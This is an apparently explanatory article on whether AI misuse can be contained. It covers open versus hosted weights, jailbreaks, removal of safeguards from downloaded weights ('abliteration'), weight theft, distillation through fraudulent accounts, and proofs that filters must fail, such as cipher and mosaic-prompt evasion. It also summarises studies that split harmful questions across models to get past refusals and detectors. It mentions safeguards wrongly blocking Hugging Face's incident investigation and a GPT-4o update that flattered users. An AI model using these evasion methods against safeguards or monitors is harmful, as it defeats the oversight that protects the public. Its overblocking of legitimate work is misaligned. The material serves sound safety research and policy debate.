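# Keeping AI systems out of criminal and military misuse: whether copying and hacking make containment impossible

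## What there is to contain, and the ways around it

Containment, in debates about AI misuse, means keeping a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, either permanently or for long enough to matter. These debates mostly concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with cyberattacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that nearly all the safety policies published by leading AI developers set thresholds for both. Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A hospital looking for security flaws in its own network needs much the same skill as someone planning to hold the hospital to ransom.

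### Weights, and who holds them

Training an AI model sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to any input. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with developing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

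A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and training code.

Several arrangements fall between keeping a model entirely closed and releasing everything. Some hosted services, for example, let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers can then change how the model behaves without having its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open models, emphasizes that researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both a hosted OpenAI model and a downloadable one. The developer of a hosted model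 can still inspect the fine-tuning data or close the service.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw or correct every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected file but could not have made anyone use it. Sites that distribute models can delete their own copies, which deters casual users but does not affect copies already on private machines.

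### Where the safeguards sit

Developers place safeguards, meaning any measure intended to stop harmful use, in three positions: inside the weights, around the model, and around the user.

Developers build two main kinds of safeguards into the model itself. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this with cyber-related data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which no outsider has verified, the filtered model scored 81.0% and an unfiltered version 90.5%. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model but uses human ratings of its answers and examples of attempted misuse to train it to decline dangerous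 requests.

Filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Developers also check users' identities, monitor how accounts behave over time, and ban accounts. With such measures, in one of the better-known cases of 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do so partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

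The only safeguards sure to come with a downloaded model are those built into its weights. A developer can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but users don't have to turn them on, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Identity checks, monitoring and bans require a server between the user and the model. Once the weights are out, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

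A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the new owner can train it away. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because the user must then teach the model what it never learned. In experiments, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found filtering more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on the same skills.

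Developers of hosted models layer these measures because they assume each will sometimes fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The last layer is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which developers don't control. Most of the layers before it are gone once a hostile user has an open-weight model.

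### Four routes to a misused capability

The easiest method to try is jailbreaking a hosted model, which means giving it an input that gets it to provide help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others break a harmful task into pieces that look harmless on their own. Bengio and colleagues describe one crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, though the effort needed varies enormously with the model and the subject. A jailbreak gives the user answers but not a copy of the model. The requests also pass through the developer's servers, where staff may notice them, close the account and repair the fault.

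Tampering with released weights leaves no such trail, because the user disables the safeguards on a private machine by changing the weights or the model's internal workings. Few users have to do this themselves, since altered models are already shared online. CBS News counted more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for "abliterated", a hobbyist term for models altered by one common method. Criminal use of open-weight models is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

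A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model gains the same freedom with a more capable model, and also escapes the developer's monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025. Thefts may still have happened, since a victim may not notice the copying or may choose not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

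The remaining route is to build an equivalent model, which requires no access to the original weights. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs to gain some of the same abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The count and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and the accused companies are its competitors. The other way is independent training, which requires computing power, data and know-how. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, in documents and in what researchers remember and tell each other. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation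 RAND, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen know-how is still of little direct use to someone without the chips and engineers to apply it.

These routes are connected. If a well-funded company distils a hosted model and publishes the result, a teenager can download it in an afternoon, without making the millions of queries the company needed. A barrier's effectiveness against weak actors may therefore depend on what strong actors do with the things they obtain by getting past it.

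### Who is trying to get through

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers on AI companies by the size of the largest single operation each could mount. The figures are rough upper bounds.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | None |
| Professional working opportunistically | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
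| Criminal syndicate | 10 | Months | $1 million | Large attack infrastructure |
| Leading state service | 100 | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications |
| Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The same, with access built up over decades |

Disgruntled employees share a row with the syndicates. They have far less money and skill, but they are already inside.

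A lone offender can do little more than attempt a jailbreak or download a model that somebody else has tampered with. A criminal group can also pay for expertise or bribe an employee. A capable state service can do all four. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of sabotage threats to US developers, notes that an employee caught passing secrets may face prosecution for espionage, while a foreign service mainly risks exposure, diplomatic damage and retaliation.

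The developer's own government fits none of the rows, because it does not need to break in. It can buy access as a customer, and it makes the laws the developer must follow. Technical accounts of misuse tend to omit this legal power. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an adversary (technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time), and none of them covers legal power.

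Developers are often vague even about the attackers they have in mind. Of the twelve company policies that Zhang compared, one specified an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others referred to "well-resourced" actors without specifying the resources, and a few described no attacker. It is hard to assess a claim that a safeguard works or fails without knowing which attackers it is supposed to stop.

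### Criminal misuse and military misuse

Criminal misuse is easier to define than military misuse. It means using a model to commit or prepare an act that the applicable law forbids, such as fraud, extortion or breaking into a computer network. Laws differ on marginal cases, but governments broadly agree on the main crimes.

There is no such agreement about military use. States may lawfully keep armed forces and use them in self-defence, so a tool for finding weaknesses in an enemy's air defences threatens one side and is ordinary preparation for the other. In its complaint about distillation, Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could feed American capabilities into the military and intelligence systems of authoritarian governments. Ding and Anderson report that China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of threatening military targets. Developers also sometimes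 object to what their own country's armed forces want to do with a model. "Military misuse" therefore means little unless the speaker names a standard, whether the law of armed conflict, a rival's security or a company's terms of use.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

People who call containment impossible may mean that no barrier is perfect, which hardly anyone who works on safeguards disputes. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome.

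They may instead mean that no barrier is worth building, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the weaker one. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that assembling good enough data to restore filtered knowledge could take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert labour. Judging very roughly by the RAND budgets, which are for break-ins rather than retraining, that would stop an amateur, strain a lone professional and barely trouble a syndicate. Whether the delay is worth having depends on how many dangerous people are amateurs, whether somebody better funded posts the retrained model online, and the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools and information allow.

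Barriers also hinder people who mean no harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, CBS News reports, the safeguards on leading hosted models misclassified Hugging Face's own investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff switched to open-weight models.

Some people think copying and hacking defeat any barrier that matters, so restrictions mainly burden the law-abiding. Others think imperfect barriers are worth having because they stop weaker actors and delay stronger ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a version of this second position, proposing that developers release weights in tiers and hold back those they cannot release safely. Among people who expect containment to fail, some favour open release so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. Others would put the effort into preparing hospitals, networks and public health systems for the attacks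 that get through. A few of them argue instead that nobody should build dangerous models, because nobody can contain them.

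## The case that containment is impossible

A barrier that leaks may still be worth having, so anyone who thinks containment is hopeless has to show that the leaks add up. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Knowledge that is useful for medicine, industry or defence is also useful for attack, so a developer cannot remove the harmful part and keep the rest.
2. Every safeguard is either software or a rule that people apply, and both have faults.
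3. An attacker needs to find one fault, while a defender has to close them all.
4. Some attackers have the money and patience to keep looking.
5. Nobody can recall a file once other people have copied it.
6. Any capability that exists will therefore eventually reach those who want it.

This argument depends on patient attackers, because a fault that nobody looks for does no harm, but people who make it often leave them out. Suppose each attempt on a safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the defender learns nothing from the failures. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, in a thousand attempts, and above 99% in five thousand. If the attackers want a file, one success also serves everyone who later receives a copy, much as one unprotected copy of a film defeats the copy protection on all the others.

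### Suleyman's two claims

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes a widely read version of this pessimistic case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Bhaskar. They describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. They expect AI and synthetic biology to be especially hard to contain because both have many uses, improve very fast, let small groups do disproportionate damage, and increasingly operate without supervision. States also want these technologies for strategic advantage, companies want them for profit, and researchers share their methods openly.

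Suleyman nevertheless ends the first chapter by insisting that containment "must be possible", and he closes the book with ten steps toward it, from computer code to international treaties. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, objected that the history Suleyman recounts undermines his call for containment. One of the book's examples is the Ottoman Empire's failed attempt to restrict the printing press.

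The objection is fair, since needing containment is no evidence that anyone can achieve it. But the historical record is more mixed than the "law" suggests. In an Axios interview, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman cited the safety of modern aircraft as a success for containment and credited it to strict licensing. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, he adds that governments were able to ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed.

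The excerpt also lists questions for judging how containable a technology is. AI does badly on most of them because it is general-purpose, made of software and strategically valuable. It does better on physical constraints, since advanced chips require specialised materials, machines and knowledge that are highly concentrated. Suleyman thinks this helps containment in the near term.

Suleyman's definition of containment is also stricter than most debates about misuse require. In the book it means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down a whole technology. A government could fail at that and still keep one model's hacking ability away from most thieves for a year. Suleyman also worries that governments frightened of catastrophe may try to contain technology through mass surveillance. He thinks a society could escape the harm from uncontrolled AI and still become a dystopia.

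### Security researchers and the export ban

In June 2026 a large group of security professionals made a narrower, more practical version of the case. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a public model with the abilities of its restricted Mythos models plus safeguards against use for hacking. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the government's concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found a universal one, which would work across most harmful requests in a domain.

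More than a hundred security executives and researchers, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They argued that other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.7, could do what the jailbreak allowed. They said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private.

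One signatory, Katie Moussouris of the firm Luta Security, had read the research paper that prompted the order. She said the researchers got past Fable 5's refusal with requests that were defensive in form, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She argued that removing the model's ability to answer such requests would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. Her example is good evidence that useful and harmful knowledge are inseparable, at least in computer security.

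The letter is weaker evidence that restrictions achieve nothing. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the other signatories were probably relying on reports of it. They based their comparison between models on their daily work, which carries less weight than a published test would. They also accepted that some restrictions might be justified if they were supported by scientific evidence and went no further than public safety required.

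Tom Uren went further that month in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, where he called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He urged governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had made a similar forecast in April. He said in WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that people should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months. Some of the spread has already happened. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models are capable enough to be useful to attackers.

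### What the theorems prove

These are forecasts by experienced people, and they could be wrong. Several theoretical papers go further and try to prove that certain safeguards must fail.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined filters that judge text by its meaning rather than by searching for particular words or patterns. They began with a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it behaves that way. Acting as malware is one such behavior, so no filter can correctly separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones.

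Rice's theorem concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, but they cite the persistent difficulty of detecting viruses as a sign that the practical problem is hard too. The theorem also does not rule out an overcautious filter that blocks every program it cannot show to be safe. Such a filter would block all harmful code, along with a great deal of harmless code.

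Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It makes two assumptions. The model can rewrite its output according to any reversible rule that the user supplies, as with a cipher, and the filter sees only the rewritten output. The proof then runs by contradiction:

- Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Choose a group of forbidden texts and an equally large group of permitted ones, and pair them off.
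- Let the user's rule replace each forbidden text with its permitted partner. The user receives a permitted text, reverses the rule and recovers the forbidden one.
- A disguised forbidden text has the same meaning for someone who can reverse the disguise, so a filter that judges by meaning ought to have blocked it.
- The filter cannot tell which rule the user holds, and the same reasoning applies to every permitted text. A consistent filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

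This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions, namely that a model can reliably follow complicated rules and that an attacker knows exactly which texts a filter permits. Models in 2023 often made mistakes when following such rules, although Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to fix that. Attackers seldom know exactly what a filter permits. The proof doesn't cover a filter that reads the user's instructions along with the answer, though such a filter still faces the difficulty with judging programs. The paper did not study methods that inspect the model's internal workings, so the proof doesn't cover those either. Not every filter has to let some harmful content through. A developer could restrict a model to a fixed list of approved questions and answers and check every combination in advance, but this would take a great deal of work and leave the model little more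 useful than a lookup table.

Besides using filters, developers train models to behave well. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows, within its mathematical framework, that if training makes a behaviour rarer but leaves it some chance of appearing, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more probable. A toy calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a model's text is a blend of two sources, a harmless one and a harmful one that contributes only a millionth. If each sentence in a prompt is twice as likely under the harmful source, each sentence doubles the odds that the continuation will be harmful. Twenty such sentences bring the odds to about even, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

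The proof establishes that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't show how to find one. It covers the model's own training, and doesn't establish whether a separate filter would catch the answer. A prompt can draw out an ability the model has, but it is a poor way to supply one the model never learned, which is part of the case for removing hazardous material from the training data.

The newest of these results, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concerns filters that sit outside a model and have less computing power than it. Roughly, a user can wrap a request in a puzzle that the model can solve and the filter cannot, so the filter has no efficient way to tell a dangerous request from an innocent one. The proof depends on standard assumptions in cryptography about which problems are too hard to solve in reasonable time. Nobody has proved those assumptions,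 but most secure communication relies on them. The paper draws the philosophical conclusion that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. In practice, a developer cannot guarantee safety with an external filter that is weaker than the model. A filter with access to the model's internals might do better, as might one as powerful as the model, though the latter would cost much more to run.

Glukhov and colleagues still supported safeguards. They concluded that developers should stop expecting a better classifier to solve the problem and should treat it as a computer security problem, since security engineers routinely manage risks they cannot eliminate. They recommended standard measures, including access controls and user monitoring.

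### Harmless requests that add up to harm

People could get around even a filter that judged every message perfectly. A person can divide a harmful project into parts, ask for each part separately, and put the answers together. The filter checks each answer separately, and none breaks a rule on its own. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts and note that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction. His robots could not knowingly harm a human, but several of them could each perform an innocent-looking step toward a poisoning.

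The parts can go to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without them. Their tasks included producing insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets, and the combination succeeded at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model never had to produce anything objectionable, so a developer who tests its own model in isolation could pass it as safe and miss the harm.

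*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps an attacker who faces strong safeguards. Most earlier tests were too easy, because a weak model without safeguards could already answer the questions. The researchers generated 4,800 biology questions and kept only the fifty that strong models agreed on, models with good safety training refused to answer, and weak models got wrong. They then put these questions to leading models in several ways, using a small open-weight model to split each question and assemble the answers.

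| Model | Asked directly | Best of the jailbreaks tested | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The figures are the share of questions answered correctly, using the researchers' improved method of splitting. Splitting made the most difference for GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the innocent-looking parts. An ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test is limited evidence for the larger argument. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing earns some marks, and choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project in a laboratory.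 The researchers also assumed an answer was right if strong models agreed on it.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether monitoring could catch the split requests. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. An off-the-shelf detector that looked at one message at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The researchers then kept up to thirty of each user's most suspicious messages and had a detector judge them together. This raised the trained detector's score only slightly, to 0.79, but raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86.

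Looking at the user's whole history therefore restores some of the ability to detect misuse that is lost when attackers split up a task, but when attackers hid their requests among many harmless ones, every detector raised considerably more false alarms. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's messages to one account. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation suggest that well-funded customers can evade such tracing. If an attacker spreads the parts across several companies, or runs one of the models on their own computer, no provider has the full history.

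### From "some bypass exists" to "everyone gets through"

The theorems and experiments make it very likely that most useful safeguards have some bypass. But containment is impossible only if the people who want a capability can also find a bypass, get the resources it requires, and use it before somebody closes it.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a user can extract any forbidden text through a filter that permits only two different answers, because each reply can carry one binary digit. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 requests. The filter fails in theory, but a provider that counts requests would have many chances to notice the extraction.

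Bypasses also differ in how much skill they take. Someone who splits up a harmful task has to know, or find out, how the parts fit together. In the extreme case the parts are single letters, and anyone who knows the right order already has the text. This requirement protects less than it once did, since the small model in the experiment by Brown and colleagues split up the questions without knowing enough to answer them itself. It probably protects more when the project involves equipment and months of practical work.

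Repeated attempts don't always favour the attacker either. The earlier calculation assumed that the defender learns nothing from failed attempts, which may be true when someone attacks a downloaded model in private. But the provider of a hosted service can see each attempt. If a project takes fifty requests and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the user, the attacker must escape detection every time, and the chance of doing so is 0.95^50, or about 8%. This calculation is too favourable to the defender, because a monitor that sensitive would probably also flag many innocent customers, and real requests are not independent. Still, it shows that one success is enough for only some kinds of attack. It is enough for a thief who copies a model's weights, but a jailbreak yields answers only until the provider notices and repairs the fault.

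Saxe (2026), a critic of restrictions, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers already have powerful open-weight models, which they can strip of safeguards and train further for hacking. He nonetheless expects them to avoid hosted models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. He therefore accepts that monitoring has some effect, even if it only sends attackers elsewhere. Saxe also observes that tools for AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) have been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. If he is right, a capability can reach those who want it and still do less damage than people first expected.

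Some steps of the argument therefore deserve more confidence than others. Mathematical proofs show that particular classes of filter and training cannot be perfect, but they rely on assumptions that real systems only partly meet. The claim that every other safeguard has a fault is a well-supported generalisation from experience. It is practically certain that nobody can recall a copied file, but this matters only once somebody has released or stolen the weights. The extent of dual use varies by field. Moussouris's example suggests that it is close to total in software security, whereas data filtering seems able to remove some hazardous biology while keeping most of a model's usefulness.

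A proof cannot settle how many attackers will persist, how much effort or money a bypass will take, or how soon anyone will be able to download an equivalent model. That delay may matter most for hacking. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones. A lag that short weakens hopes of permanent containment, but it still delays access. Uren and Graham both want governments and companies to prepare before dangerous capabilities become common, which makes sense only if there is time to do so.

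## The case that imperfect containment is worth having

People who defend imperfect barriers accept that some attackers will get through. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to keep most jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones very expensive to produce.

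Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make a similar argument, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report compares safeguards with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection, but which together reduce the risk substantially. Imperfect safeguards make misuse harder, so some attackers give up and the rest take longer, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

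### What a barrier costs an attacker

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned this reasoning into a model that a developer could use to estimate risk. The group included AISI staff. They considered novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a hosted model's help. In simplified form, the expected harm in a year is

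a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and P is the average chance of success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the model gives the marginal risk.

P depends on how quickly an attacker's chance of success rises with time spent, and on how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards slow this rise because attackers need extra hours to get the same help. To estimate those hours, the developer has a red team (people hired to attack the system) try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have lost their account.

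Suppose 40 novices are each willing to spend ten weeks on an attempt, but only 10 of them would spend twenty. With an unprotected model, they could all finish in ten weeks. If safeguards add another ten weeks of failed requests and replacement accounts, 30 of them would give up, though anyone patient enough could still succeed.

Clymer and colleagues also expect the developer to keep looking for faults after release. It would pay people who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, but the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit because novices need time to complete a harmful project. A developer that repaired the fault or restricted access within a month would have stayed below the limit.

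The three-month figure comes from example settings in what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle attacks that take only days. The model probably suits a long laboratory project better than a quick attack with malicious code. It doesn't cover criminal syndicates or state services.

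Anthropic has since proposed judging jailbreaks by similar measures. Under its draft framework, according to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers more than they can easily get elsewhere, or saves them significant skill, time or resources. The security researchers who defended Fable 5 said other models could already do what its jailbreak allowed. If they were right, the jailbreak would count as minor under the framework. Anthropic has an interest in how its own failures are graded, and it has asked governments and outside researchers to criticise the framework.

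### Whether layers fail together

Anthropic says no single mechanism protecting Fable 5 is perfect, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Combining mechanisms helps less when they fail on the same requests. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose a harmful request has to get past a model's refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss exactly the same requests, the second and third add nothing, and 10% get through. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if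 they were perfectly correlated.

Even a small weakness shared by all three layers can let many more harmful requests through. Suppose 1% of harmful requests use a trick that defeats every layer, while failures on the other requests are independent and each layer still misses 10% overall. About 1.1% of harmful requests would get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent.

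There is some reason to expect filters built from AI models to share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and check software, cites research finding that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. It also describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common.

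A determined attacker may also be able to defeat the layers separately. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several of them. If an attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, and a trick that beats one layer still works with the other layers in place, the tries needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. If each try has a 10% chance of beating a given layer, getting through three layers takes about thirty tries, compared with an average of a thousand if the layers are independent and can only be attacked together.

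*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an accident in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the break-up disabled two more, and only the last one held. The accident supports both sides of the argument, because one event defeated three supposedly separate protections, but the designers were right to include a fourth.

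Developers and governments therefore gain most from safeguards that fail for different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of controlling the reagents needed for a biological attack. The wording that got past a chatbot's filter is unlikely to fool a supplier who checks orders for dangerous materials. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with the other techniques' failures.

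### Making failed attempts expensive

The earlier calculation gave an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try about a 63% chance of success in 1,000 tries, with no penalty for failing. Now suppose that each failed try also carries a 5% chance of a ban. A try can succeed, fail and end in a ban, or fail and leave the account open for another. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is therefore

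0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. An attacker needs about 50 accounts on average.

The attacker still needs 1,000 tries on average, so bans haven't made the safeguards themselves any harder to beat. But the attacker now needs 50 accounts to make those tries, and each ban gives the provider's staff another chance to connect the accounts to one person. That would discourage an amateur if the provider checks identities well, but it would be only a small obstacle for a company able to run anything like the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation.

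The result also depends heavily on the first figure. If the layers fail together and 10% of tries succeed, an attacker's first account has about a 69% chance of getting through before it is banned. Bengio and colleagues report that in developers' tests of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get around safeguards, sophisticated attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would be about 7% per try, much closer to the pessimistic 10% than to the optimistic figure.

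Bank card PINs offer a comparison. A random six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, but *AdaptAuth* (2025) cites a finding that it protects well against online guessing if the account locks for 24 hours after three failures. At three guesses a day, a thief would cover about 0.1% of the possible PINs in a year. A thief who could test guesses on a private copy of the system would be able to try them all. Someone also has to enforce the limit, and *AdaptAuth* cites a survey in which 126 of 150 web applications still allowed a login after 100 failed attempts.

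A downloaded model is like the private copy. Nobody sees the failed tries, so the chance of a ban is zero, and the chance of eventual success becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.001, or certainty, for anyone who keeps trying. The owner will need far fewer than a thousand tries, because they can switch off the filters and face only the refusal training. If that training misses 10% of harmful requests, 22 independent tries give about a 90% chance of success.

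### Time for defenders to prepare

The time before people can download an equivalent model is still useful to defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap, which the institute put at four to seven months, as a "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and repair flaws in their own software before the same hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. Attackers who later get an equivalent model cannot exploit the repaired flaws.

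AISI considers this more pressing because in April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

Defenders may not be able to use the whole delay before an open-weight model catches up with a hosted one. If the delay is six months and a hospital waits two months for access to the hosted model, it has four months left to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that how well society can protect itself depends on the time between developers telling governments about a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible people.

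A well-run software company can do a lot in four months, but a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may manage much less. AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other capabilities. The delay that restrictions provide may also shrink. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that limiting capabilities becomes less feasible as ever smaller groups become able to train advanced systems.

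### Amodei's three measures

In July 2026 this way of thinking became part of a public argument over Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and there was talk in Washington of a ban. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing curbs. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of lobbying against Chinese competitors to protect its business.

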